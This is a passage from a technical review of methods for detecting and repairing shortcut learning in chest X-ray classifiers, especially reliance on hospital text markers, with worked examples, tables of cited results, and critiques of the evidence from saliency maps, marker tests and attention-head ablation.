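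Saliency maps and performance often did not improve together. In the pneumonia task, one method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap between the most influential pixels and the radiologists' boxes fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08. Another raised the overlap to 0.17, the highest of any method, but its AUC was only 0.49, no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues therefore doubt that saliency maps can show whether a network has learned shortcuts.

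This is a strong argument against passing a classifier on the grounds that its saliency maps highlight the lungs, but a weaker one against using the maps to look for markers. Projection changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso, so a network can use it without looking outside the lungs, whereas a marker has a definite location. When the researchers made an artificial dataset with a box in one corner as the shortcut, better maps did go with better performance. But the saliency maps of a network that had never seen the box in training still gave it weight, even though the network didn't rely on it to classify the images.

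### Candidates from inside the network

Recent methods search a network's internal values for recognisable concepts and use a language model to label them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applied one such method to a model that sorted CheXpert images into normal and abnormal. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads.

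Fel, Kowal and colleagues automated more of the search in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal values that RAD-DINO, an existing network, computes from radiographs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses those values using a small number of active features. Theirs had 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active for any one patch of an image. A feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as a tube or a rib.

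The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images with collapsed lung from images without it. They showed the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the five radiographs that most strongly activated each feature, with the active patches highlighted. The model scored from 0 to 10 how likely each feature was to be a shortcut, and 38 features scored at least 8. One of these, which scored 9, responded to the top border of the image with "burned-in portable/upright text and side markers". Others responded to the leads of heart monitors and to black padding at the bottom edge.

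The instructions gave some hints, listing burned-in text, markers, image borders and medical devices among the possible shortcuts. They did not name chest drains specifically, but the model also flagged features that responded to drains, which perfectly predicted the disease in the 1,152 training images. This suggests that such a review can find a cue that nobody has named, although a drain is an obvious example of a medical device.

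Fel and colleagues then trained a classifier with a penalty for relying on the flagged features. In the patient group where the classifier did worst, accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training on these images and 56.0% with training on balanced data. With the penalty, several versions matched or exceeded the balanced result. But this improvement is evidence about drains, because the groups differed in whether patients had a drain and a collapsed lung, not in their markers. In addition, 18 of the 38 flagged features also passed a separate review that looked only for tubes. The researchers did not remove or swap the text, so that feature remains a candidate.

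Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the attention head that focused on corner text. This had no specific effect on the diagnosis, so they switched off two more heads. The diagnosis then changed in 9.8% of the images where the first head had focused on the corner and in 11.7% of the rest. They take this as further evidence that many components carry the text signal, but they chose the two extra heads because those heads had concentrated attention, and they give no evidence that the heads responded to text. A marker test would have captured the effect of the text regardless of how many components carried it.

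### From candidate to marker test

Both studies that planted cues on radiographs used a form of marker test to establish the ground truth. Adebayo and colleagues used the spurious score, and Sun and colleagues selected images whose prediction flipped. Explanations are useful for proposing cues because they can cover the whole image and many internal features at once. To check whether the classifier relies on a proposed cue, the tester has to edit the cue and measure the output.

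Testers often need to split a candidate into parts before testing it. For example, the feature that Fel and colleagues found combines the word "PORTABLE", a side marker and the edge of the image. A tester would insert the word, swap the side marker and change the border separately, each with a suitable control edit. If only the word shifts the score, the other two may have been highlighted just because they are next to it.

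The tester should also find candidates on one set of images and test them on another, so that chance patterns in the first set don't count twice. With 38 candidates and a 5% significance level, about two would appear to shift the score by chance even if the classifier ignored them all. The tester can use a stricter level or repeat the test for the few markers that appear to have an effect. Testing a marker takes little work once it has been cut out, so the tester should also include every marker that clearly differs between hospitals, even if no saliency map highlights it.

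## Does a small shift after a fix show that the fix worked?

A developer whose classifier relies on markers can balance the training data, erase the markers, or penalise the network for using them. The obvious check afterwards is to repeat the marker test and see whether the shift has shrunk. A small shift may mean that the fix worked, but it may also mean that the new classifier responds weakly to everything, including disease, or that the test marker never reached the classifier.

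### The same test on the old and new classifiers

Many fixes involve training on edited images, which can make a network less sensitive to editing. To account for this, the tester runs the old and new classifiers on the same images, with the same pasted markers and control edits, and subtracts the control shift from the marker shift for each classifier. Suppose a swap moves the old classifier's log odds by 1.8, and pasting a marker back into its own image moves them by 1.2. For the new classifier, the shifts are 0.6 and 0. The effect of the swap has fallen by two-thirds, but the part due to the marker is still 0.6.

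The control edit has to closely resemble the edit being tested. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, looked for shortcuts in photographs by editing suspected cues and comparing the effects with those of control edits. Alavi also tested 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of them when the controls were simple pixel changes, but none when the controls were similar placebos.

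A fix can also shrink all of a classifier's log odds. Suppose the marker shift falls from 2.0 to 0.5, but the average gap between images with and without pneumonia also falls, from 4.0 to 1.0. The marker still has half as much effect as the disease. The tester should therefore report the marker shift alongside this gap, and give each classifier its own threshold when counting flips.

A classifier that gives every radiograph the same score passes any marker test. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) penalised language models for relying on a chosen cue. When the penalty was too strong, a model gave the same answer to every input.

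The tester has to check that the classifier still detects disease after the fix, but the AUC on ordinary test images is a poor measure of this. If markers predict disease in those images, a classifier that stops using them should do slightly worse. In a better test set, each marker appears equally often in images with and without the disease.

Training on edited images can also damage disease detection if some of the edits alter the disease itself. In one of Alavi's experiments, a fix taught networks to ignore the backgrounds of bird photographs. Accuracy in the hardest group of images fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the training images showed a bird of the wrong class under the original label. Selby and colleagues' text-removal tool occasionally painted over part of the lungs, so a developer who trains on its output should check for this kind of damage.

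Finally, the tester needs to train several networks with the fix and several without it. Xing and colleagues found that flip rates for their strongest link varied between networks with a standard deviation of 20 points. If flip rates vary that much in the tester's networks, the difference between two single networks has a standard deviation of about 28 points even if the fix does nothing, so a drop from 60% to 35% could easily be chance. With five networks of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, and the same drop would be fairly convincing. Using the same random seeds and data splits for both groups may reduce the noise further.

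### Checking that the test can detect reliance

If the old and new classifiers both shift by 0.1, neither may rely on markers, or the pasted markers may lack something the networks respond to, such as the dark rim around a lead letter. To check whether the test can detect reliance, the tester can train another network with a planted shortcut and run the same test on it. If that network also barely shifts, the test cannot detect reliance, and a small shift after a fix is not evidence that the fix worked.

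A planted shortcut is most useful if its markers are real. The tester can select training images so that one hospital's lead marker appears on most images of diseased patients and few of the others, without pasting anything. The tester then checks whether pasted markers can detect the reliance that the network learned from real ones. A network trained on images with the same markers, but no link between marker and disease, serves as a control and should shift very little.

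A test may detect a network's reliance on a marker that perfectly predicts the label but miss the weaker reliance that remains after a partly successful fix, so the tester should plant links of several strengths between marker and label. But a network may not learn a weak link. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, varied how well the thickness of handwritten digits predicted their class. Fixes made no substantial difference until the link exceeded 85%, probably because the networks hardly used thickness at weaker links. On chest radiographs with patient sex as the shortcut, several fixes helped at 70% to 85%. The tester therefore has to confirm that each network learned its planted shortcut, for example by comparing its AUC on images where the marker agrees with the label and on images where it disagrees.

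### Symbols tied to five diagnoses

Palepu and Beam built such a comparison with planted symbols. They assigned one symbol to each of five findings and stamped them onto training radiographs from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They stamped about 81% of the images with the symbols for the findings they had and 9% with the symbols for the findings they did not have, and left 10% unstamped.

Palepu and Beam compared two ways of training the same type of image network. One was ordinary supervised training on the five labels, which produced what the study calls the CNN. The other was CLIP, which trains the network to match each radiograph with its written report. They expected CLIP to ignore the symbols because the reports do not mention them. They then trained all the networks further (fine-tuning) on about 2,200 Stanford radiographs without symbols.

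The test images were 234 other Stanford radiographs, in three versions. The first had no symbols. In the second, every image with a given finding carried that finding's symbol, so the symbol agreed with the label. In the third, every image without a given finding carried that finding's symbol, so the symbol contradicted the label. The table gives the average AUC over the five findings.

| Network | No symbols | Symbol agrees | Symbol contradicts |
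|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, trained without symbols | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| CNN, trained with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same CNN after fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, trained with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same CLIP network after fine-tuning | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |
| CLIP, trained without symbols, after fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |

The first row shows that stamping a symbol on an image does not disturb a network that never learned what the symbol stands for. The network in the second row relied almost entirely on the symbols. Its AUC of 0.001 means that it ranked almost every image with a misleading symbol above every image that really showed the disease. It still scored 0.872 on images without symbols, as good as the network trained without them, so a test on unmarked images would have missed the problem.

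Fine-tuning on clean images did almost nothing to repair the CNN. This makes sense, because images without symbols don't train a network to change its response to the symbols. Retraining a classifier on radiographs with the markers erased could have the same problem.

CLIP did much better after fine-tuning, but it still relied on the symbols. With misleading symbols, it ranked a disease-free image above a diseased one in about 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for the CLIP network trained without symbols. The comparison with the CNN is also not quite fair, because the CLIP network received a new output layer trained only on clean images, whereas the CNN kept one that had already learned to link symbols to findings. Giving the CNN a new output layer too would show how much of the difference comes from CLIP. Palepu and Beam also trained only one network of each kind, so the gap could partly reflect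 chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.012 against 0.648.

### A tag that vanished from the explanation

Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) tested a fix on Attri-Net, the interpretable classifier from the previous section, using a tag that looks more like real hospital text. They added "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert training images that showed an enlarged heart. They then trained one network as usual and another with guidance, which penalises any part of the explanation that falls outside a chosen region. They chose the centre of the image, which excluded the tag.

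The confounder sensitivity metric from the previous section, applied to the average explanation for an enlarged heart, fell from 0.747 without guidance to 0.002 with it. The guided network's explanation therefore hardly highlighted the tag.

The change in the explanations is weaker evidence of a repair than it appears, because the guidance directly penalised explanations that highlighted the tag. Sun and colleagues do not report how far either network's predictions moved when the tag was added or removed. Attri-Net computes its prediction only from the explanation, so this change is stronger evidence than a similar change in an ordinary heatmap. But the part of the network that produces the explanation can use the whole image, so a tag in the corner could still strengthen the map over the heart. The prediction would then depend on the tag even though the explanation no longer highlighted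 it.

An insertion test would settle this, and it would be easy to run because the tag is digital text. The tester would add the tag to images that lack it, run both networks and compare the shifts. Moving the tag into the central region would be a stricter test, because the guidance did not penalise anything there. The tester should also record the scores for other diseases, because the unguided network's explanation for edema contained faint traces of the tag. The researchers had tied the tag only to enlarged hearts, but the traces probably appeared because the two conditions often occur together.

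Guidance may also reduce accuracy. When the researchers guided Attri-Net towards typical disease locations on the ordinary CheXpert images, its AUC fell from 0.873 to 0.848. They suggest that the unguided network used irrelevant features, but the rough outlines of the disease locations may also have excluded useful ones.

### Two studies of fixes without a marker test

Müller and Berens compared fixes on a larger scale, but none of their shortcuts was a marker. On CheXpert, patient sex predicted pleural effusion in 95% of the training images. On retinal scans, the presence of a filter that removed certain fine patterns predicted drusen, small deposits under the retina, also in 95%. The fixes included rebalancing, which shows the network the rarer combinations of disease and shortcut more often, and disentanglement, which separates the network's internal values into a part for the disease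 and a part for the shortcut. The disentanglement methods included dCor and MMD, which use different measures of how strongly the two parts depend on each other.

The researchers trained five networks per method and tested them on images in which the link between shortcut and disease was reversed. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict the shortcut from the disease part of each network's internal values.

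| Method | Effusion AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading sex | Drusen AUC, link reversed | Accuracy of reading the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Rebalancing and dCor | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
| Rebalancing and MMD | 0.77 | 60% | 0.93 | 96% |

Guessing would give 50% in the accuracy columns. The filter was easier to read from the networks in the last row than from the unrepaired ones, but the last-row networks performed much better when the filter's link to drusen was reversed. A network can therefore encode a cue more clearly yet rely on it less, so a developer can't judge a fix only by whether the marker is still detectable inside the network.

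The reversed test set resembles Palepu and Beam's images with contradictory symbols, except that it contains a different selection of patients. It shows that predictions improved as a group, but not how much any one prediction depends on the shortcut. The researchers could have done an insertion test by testing each scan with and without the retinal filter. Every method scored 0.98 or 0.99 on the ordinary test scans, none of which had the filter, so those scans could not reveal the differences between the methods.

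In *Localized Shortcut Removal*, Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) inserted cues that resemble markers, but into everyday photographs. Their fix places a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. The lens is trained to repaint small parts of the image in the way that most worsens the classifier's predictions, so it tends to erase small shortcuts. The researchers trained three networks per condition and tested them on images without the cue.

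| Planted cue | Accuracy without lens | Accuracy with lens |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten classes of object | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| Dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| None, geese and pelicans | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Watermark | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens clearly helped the networks learn about the objects, except perhaps with the watermark, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. But accuracy on clean images does not measure how a network responds to the cue. Palepu and Beam's CNN relied almost completely on symbols, yet it also did well on clean images. This was probably because some of its training images had no symbols or wrong ones, so it also had to learn about the lungs.

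Müller and colleagues also trained the lens on chest radiographs of patients with COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither. Heatmaps highlighted text in the corners of the images without the lens and more of the lungs with it. The researchers had no test images free of shortcuts and relied on the heatmaps, so they did not measure how much markers still affected the diagnosis.

### When preprocessing hides the test marker

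Some fixes change the image before the classifier receives it, for example by applying a lens, blackening the corners or cropping the edges. If the tester pastes the test marker into a corner that the preprocessing blackens, the classifier receives the same image with and without the marker. The shift is then zero, but the network may rely on markers as much as before.

The tester can easily recognise this false pass by looking at individual shifts. A network's output almost always changes at least slightly when a pixel changes, so a shift of exactly zero in every image suggests that the marker never reached the network. A lens that repaints the marker imperfectly would leave small shifts instead, so the tester should also save and inspect the images that enter the network.

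A tester can solve this problem by testing the classifier twice. The first test keeps the preprocessing on, and the tester pastes markers in every position where they occur in the hospital's images, including beside the shoulders and below the arms. The second turns the preprocessing off to measure whether the network still relies on markers. If the network does, the system is safe only as long as the preprocessing catches every marker, and Selby and colleagues' tool missed some.

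The marker's size matters as well as its position. The lens for chest radiographs could repaint 0.25% of an image without a penalty. On a 224×224-pixel image, that is about 125 pixels, or one marker 11 pixels across. The lens might erase a lone "R" but leave part of "PORTABLE", so the test should include both markers.

### When the test repeats the training markers

Another common fix is to paste markers onto training images at random, so that they no longer predict disease. Suppose a developer does this with 20 marker designs and the tester uses the same 20. A small shift shows that those designs have little effect on the classifier. The classifier may still respond to a lead letter with blurred edges, or to the initials of a technologist who joined later.

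Networks can respond to lettering that differs from what they learned. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, carry a Chinese watermark, usually the name of a factory or contact person. They overlaid Chinese text with different wording from these watermarks on every test image. One widely used network's average predicted probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points, and its accuracy on images of cartons rose by 40 points. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, though much of that drop probably came from the text obscuring the objects.

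A classifier's reliance on a marker can extend to new lettering, but a fix may not extend as far. Li and colleagues also designed a fix that overlays the watermark on training images at random. Testing that fix with the same watermark would show whether the classifier still relies on the watermark, but not whether it relies on other text.

Using the same editing tool for training and testing causes a related problem. Alavi used an image generator to change the backgrounds of photographs and checked the results automatically, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check changed the type of background. A network trained on such edits would have learned little about ignoring backgrounds. If the same generator were used for testing, most of the test images would also keep their original type of background, so the average shift would be small even if the network still relied on backgrounds.

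The tester can avoid both problems by setting some markers aside before the developer begins the repair. These should include whole marker styles, ideally from another hospital, and some genuine lead letters. If the shift is 0.1 for the training markers and 1.2 for those set aside, the classifier has learned to ignore particular designs but not markers in general.

### When another cue takes over

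A fix can stop a classifier from relying on markers and still leave it relying on something else. DeGrave and colleagues suspected this had happened when cropping out the markers did not significantly improve their classifiers' performance on external images. Li and colleagues tested the idea on composite pictures of cars, in which the background and a nearby object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. Many fixes reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other.

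Alavi later measured this pattern on the same kind of images. JTT, which trains a network and then retrains it with extra weight on its mistakes, closed the accuracy gap due to backgrounds. But after the fix, accuracy on images with a misleading nearby object was 16.4 points below the network's normal accuracy, a wider gap than before.

Such a result does not necessarily mean that the classifier has started to rely more on the remaining cue. Alavi analysed a simplified model in which each cue adds a fixed amount to the log odds when it points to the right answer and subtracts that amount when it points to the wrong one. Suppose the lungs contribute 2, the marker 1.5 and the projection 3, and consider patients with the disease.

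| Marker | Projection | Log odds before the fix | Log odds after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

At a threshold of zero, the classifier detects the disease in the first row before the fix but misses it afterward. It still relies on projection just as much, but the fix removed the effect of the marker, which had been offsetting the misleading projection. The worst case, in the second row, improves, although the classifier still gets it wrong.

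Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Teaching networks to ignore the watermark raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 85.8%. But in images where only the background was misleading, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 86.2%. When the fix covered both cues, accuracy in the worst group reached 98.2%. In a larger experiment with eight planted cues, a fix for four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only the other cues were misleading.

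The tester should run the before-and-after test on other candidate cues as well as the marker. If the shift due to projection is unchanged, the classifier already relied on projection before the fix. If the shift grows, the classifier has switched to projection. The tester should also report accuracy for each combination of cues, which takes planning because some combinations are rare. Both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of Li and colleagues' training images, and their test sets contained every combination equally often.

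A developer can try to repair several cues at once, but current methods usually need a list of them. *MIMM-X* (2025) describes a test on CheXpert in which both sex and age predicted effusion. Its method and rebalancing removed most of the information about sex and age from the features used for effusion, while other methods left enough to predict them with more than 60% accuracy. The study leaves unknown cues, and sets of more than three, to future work. The marker test is also harder to interpret when a classifier can use one cue in place of another.

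### Ignoring a marker and performing well elsewhere

Developers usually repair a classifier because they want it to work at other hospitals. A marker test doesn't measure this directly. Veitch and colleagues separate the two aims by defining counterfactual invariance:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every z and z′

X(z) is the radiograph a patient would have had with marker z, and X(z′) is the radiograph with marker z′ and everything else the same. A classifier is counterfactually invariant to markers if its output is the same for both. A swap test checks this invariance on a sample of images and markers, but only to the extent that the pasted marker resembles a real one.

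Invariance helps at a new hospital under certain conditions. Veitch and colleagues consider cases such as diagnosis from an image, where the disease affects the image and not the other way round. If the new hospital has the same disease rate and differs only in how markers are linked to disease, the invariant classifier that performs best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier at the new hospital.

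Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. In Zech and colleagues' study, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH, and hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients. Even when the conditions hold, the result means only that no other invariant classifier would do better, so this one may still not be good enough.

A classifier can also do well at another hospital while relying heavily on markers. Palepu and Beam's CNN, trained on one hospital's radiographs, reached an AUC of 0.872 on another hospital's radiographs when those had no symbols. It would have failed if the second hospital had begun using the symbols differently.

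Veitch and colleagues also derive a check that needs no edited images. For diagnosis, an invariant classifier should give the same distribution of scores for every marker among patients who have the disease, and likewise among those who don't. This check can flag a problem but can't replace a marker test, because a classifier can pass it even when individual scores depend on the marker, for example if the marker raises some scores and lowers others. A classifier can also fail the check without using markers if one hospital's pneumonia patients are sicker than another's.

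Requiring the same distribution of scores at both hospitals regardless of disease would be worse. Pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and NIH are so different that an accurate classifier should give different average scores at each. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments on product reviews, a penalty of this kind made models more sensitive to the cue when the penalty did not match the causal structure of the data. Applying it to radiographs could increase a classifier's reliance on markers, and the developer would need a before-and-after test to notice.

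Invariance can also reduce accuracy everywhere. The heart looks larger on a front-to-back radiograph, so its apparent size depends on both the disease and the projection. A classifier that must not respond to projection might have to discard some information about heart size that is useful at every hospital. An R in the corner does not change how the heart looks, so ignoring it should reduce accuracy much less.

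*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes shortcuts that arise from how researchers collect data from those that reflect patterns in the world. A hospital token is usually the first kind. The word "PORTABLE" is a harder case because very ill patients need portable scans at most hospitals, so the word can help predict illness at a new hospital too. A classifier that learns to ignore it may therefore do slightly worse there than it did before the fix, even though the fix did what the developer intended.

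## When can a classifier still use markers and pass the test?

A classifier that relies on a marker may keep the same score when a tester removes it, because something else in the image points to the same hospital. Another classifier may keep the same score when the tester inserts the marker, because it responds to the marker only when a second cue is present. Each classifier would pass one of these tests and fail the other.

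### Two cues that always occur together

Suppose every image from hospital A has a certain marker and a scanner signature, such as a characteristic pattern of noise, while images from hospital B have neither. Let m be 1 when the marker is present and 0 otherwise, and let s be defined the same way for the signature. The table shows four rules a classifier could learn for the log odds of pneumonia. For simplicity, the rules leave out the lungs.

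| Rule | Log odds | Removal at A | Insertion at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | −4 + 6 max(m, s) | 0 | +6 |
| Both cues are necessary | −4 + 6ms | −6 | 0 |
| The cues add up | −4 + 3m + 3s | −3 | +3 |
| Only the marker counts | −4 + 6m | −6 | +6 |

Before any editing, all four rules give log odds of 2 (probability 0.88) at A and −4 (probability 0.02) at B. The training images contain both cues or neither, so every rule fits them equally well, and no test on unedited images from these hospitals can tell the rules apart. Alavi cites a general version of this problem, in which two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable elsewhere.

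If either cue is enough, removing the marker at A doesn't change the scores because the signature is still there, so a developer who has only A's images would pass this classifier. If B later adopted A's markers, the probability for its healthy patients would rise from 0.02 to 0.88. If both cues are necessary, inserting the marker at B doesn't change the scores, but A's scores would fall to 0.02 if A changed its markers.

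The tester therefore has to run both directions and report them separately. The average size of the two shifts is 3 for each of the first three rules, so reporting only the average would hide how the rules differ. The earlier formula for separating the marker effect t from the editing effect e also fails here, because it assumes that the marker has the same effect in both images. Shifts of 0 and +6 give t = 3 and e = 3, so the tester would attribute half of the +6 shift to editing, although the marker caused all of it. Control edits would reveal the mistake, because they would show an editing effect close to zero.

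*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in experiments that copy internal values from one run of a language model into another. When either of two components is enough to produce an answer, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both components, corrupting one is enough to break it, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

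*PRISM* (2025) contains a possible example on chest radiographs. The researchers used an image generator to erase medical devices, but a classifier trained to detect devices still reported them. They think this was probably because devices and pleural effusion often occurred together in the training data, so effusion alone was enough for the classifier to report a device. However, a classifier that looked only for effusion would have done the same, and so would one that responded to traces the generator left. Adding a device to an image without effusion would show whether the classifier responded to devices at all.

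If either cue is enough on its own, removing one also makes the other more important. At A, erasing the scanner signature has no effect while the marker is there, but subtracts 6 once the marker is gone. When Wang and Lu corrected for one of the two cues in composite pictures of cars, the remaining effect of the other grew by more than 0.05 in 11.8% of cases, although the increase was usually small. A tester who can edit both cues should therefore score four versions of each image: the original, two with a single cue removed, and one with both removed.

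The two directions can also disagree simply because one uses patients whose images have a marker and the other uses patients whose images lack one. At the Adelaide hospital, many unmarked images came from mobile examinations, so an insertion test there would include unusually sick patients. Comparing the two directions within the same department and projection reduces this problem.

### The wrong version of a marker

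The two-cue model treats a marker as either present or absent, but a pasted marker may not match the one the classifier learned. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, measured how close the match has to be for a planted cue. They put a black and grey square of 3×3 pixels in the corner of small photographs and trained networks to assign any image with the square to a chosen class. The networks did this for 100% of test images when the square was in its training position, but for fewer than half when it was two or three pixels away. Darkening the square also sharply weakened its effect, while brightening it changed little.

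Training on more varied images removed most of this sensitivity. When the researchers shrank the test images by four pixels and placed them at random positions within a blank border, the ordinary networks responded to the square less than 2% of the time. Networks trained on mirrored and shrunken images containing the square still responded 100% of the time.

Text that software prints in a fixed position probably resembles the fixed square, so a tester needs to match its position closely. Technologists place lead markers by hand, so a classifier that has learned to use them should still respond to a marker pasted less exactly. The distance of two or three pixels does not apply to radiographs, because the experiment used tiny photographs and an artificial cue.

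A marker's lettering matters as well as its position. *Mark My Words* (2023) used four kinds of watermark to test 20 networks trained on ImageNet. Watermarked images were significantly easier to tell from clean ones by the networks' outputs when the watermark was Chinese than when it was one of the other three kinds. This is consistent with the presence of Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's carton images. A tester who had tried only the other kinds would have underestimated the networks' reliance on watermarks. *MiMu* (2025) also notes that a watermark's style, meaning and location affect how much a network learns to use it as a shortcut.

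Testing many versions of a marker helps only if the tester does not just average the results. Four fonts, three sizes and five positions make 60 versions. If the classifier responds to only one, with a shift of 6, the average shift is 0.1. The tester should also report the version with the largest shift and measure it again on new images, because the largest of 60 noisy results tends to be an overestimate.

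Inserting an exact copy of a marker can still fail to reveal that a classifier uses it if the tester chooses the wrong patients. Suppose a classifier responds to the word "PORTABLE" only on front-to-back images, where it appeared in training. If few of the tester's images are front-to-back, adding the word will change the classifier's output only slightly on average. Most of the edited images will also show a combination that rarely occurs in practice, a portable label on a film taken with the patient standing in the radiology department. A better test would use patients who might have had a portable X-ray.

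### Scores that have no room to move

When a score is already close to 0 or 1, rounding can hide what remains of a marker's effect. For the positive image in DeGrave and colleagues' swap, software that shows probabilities to two decimal places would display 1.00 before the swap and 0.99 after it. If a marker raised another image's log-odds from −12 to −6.4, the software would display 0.00 both times.

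Converting the displayed probabilities back to log odds does not recover the lost shift, so the tester needs the network's raw output. Even unrounded probabilities can be too coarse. A common 16-bit number format has no value between about 0.9995 and 1, so any log odds above about 8.3 become a probability of exactly 1. Because the format is much finer near 0, a tester could detect a marker's effect on very low scores but miss the same effect on very high ones.

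Raw outputs don't reveal marker use in images where the classifier's score is already at its maximum. Suppose its log odds are −4 + 6 max(m, d), where m is 1 when the marker is present, d is 1 when the lungs clearly show pneumonia, and each is otherwise 0. Inserting the marker into an image with obvious pneumonia changes nothing, while inserting it into a healthy patient's image adds 6 to the log odds. The test images should therefore include healthy patients and doubtful cases as well as clear examples of disease.

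### An attention head that favours the corner

More marker tests can narrow all these gaps. Muhumuza and Kalenzi make the broader claim, in their October 2026 study, that networks can contain components that detect markers but that no test of the output will reveal.

One vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and has 144 attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches and passes on a weighted sum of information from them. On a radiograph with text in the top-left corner, one head gave a single corner patch a weight of 0.346. The largest weight from any other head was 0.124.

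For each of 200 radiographs, the researchers divided this head's average attention to the nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to 36 patches in the centre. They counted the head as favouring the corner if the ratio was above 2, as it was in 62% of the images. The average ratio was 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the rest. They found heads that behaved similarly in two other vision transformers.

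They then checked whether the text attracted the attention head. They first covered the text with a grey box, which raised attention to the lungs from 0.0026 to 0.0202 but also drew attention to itself. When they inpainted the text instead, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the images where the head had favoured the corner and hardly changed in the others.

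This is good evidence that the head responded to something in the corner, but not that it responded to the lettering. The corners it responded to most had more contrast than the others, and the researchers call the head a detector of corner contrast. Inpainting removes the contrast along with the letters, whereas scrambling the letters would remove the text but keep most of the contrast.

Further training on chest radiographs did little to change the head. After the researchers retrained all 12 layers, it still favoured the corner in 121 of the original 123 images. They argue that text helped the network predict the labels, so training would not have discouraged attention to text and may even have reinforced it. But the share of images in which the head favoured the corner rose only from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two images, and the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2. The retraining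 also used only 200 images, which may have been too few to change a pattern the network had learned from everyday photographs.

Disabling the head in a chest classifier had no selective effect on the diagnosis. The diagnosis changed in 6 of the 123 images where the head had favoured the corner and in 4 of the other 77 (p = 0.340). Disabling three heads had no selective effect either (p = 0.532). In a second classifier, disabling the original head changed one of 200 diagnoses.

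Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to redundancy, since other components carry the same text. They argue that output tests miss the whole circuit, and that the danger appears only when the classifier moves to a hospital that marks its images differently. They therefore recommend that developers inspect attention heads before releasing a vision transformer for medical use.

### What disabling a head can and cannot show

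Research on language models gives some support for redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual heads in several model families. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that such backups can make a feature look dispensable even though the network normally uses it. The chest classifier may therefore have used text even if the test found no selective effect.

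But compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components restore about 70% of a lost effect. If the head had strongly influenced diagnoses through text, disabling it would probably have had a visible effect. The experiment may have been too small to detect one, though, because its results, 6 of 123 and 4 of 77, are compatible with a true difference of about 6 percentage points in either direction.

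Some apparent compensation may have another cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined a language model completing sentences with the right name. All seven heads that fitted the paper's account were counterweights, meaning they already opposed the main heads in the intact model. Disabling the main heads weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair. If a chest classifier works the same way, one head could use corner text to raise the score while another lowers it by nearly as much. The text would then have little net effect on the diagnosis, at least on images like those in the training data.

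Another limitation is that the researchers found the head in one network but disabled it in different classifiers. They measured the head's attention in the original network and in their own retrained versions, but did not report whether the head in the same position favoured corners in the two classifiers whose diagnoses they counted.

Redundancy among heads does not hide an effect from a test that edits the image, because erasing the text removes the input to every head at once. Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not test whether removing or inserting markers changed diagnoses. Their results therefore show a limit of disabling heads, but not whether an ordinary marker test would have found reliance on text.

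### Why attention to text need not affect the diagnosis

A head's output depends on more than its attention. If a_t is the weight it gives to patch t and v_t is the information it takes from that patch, known as the value vector, then the head passes on the sum

Σ a_t v_t

A corner patch with an attention weight of 0.346 contributes nothing if its value vector is zero. Even if the vector is large, later parts of the network may not use it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work on text-reading heads for measuring attention without checking what the attended patches encode. Their own score combines the attention weights with the value vectors.

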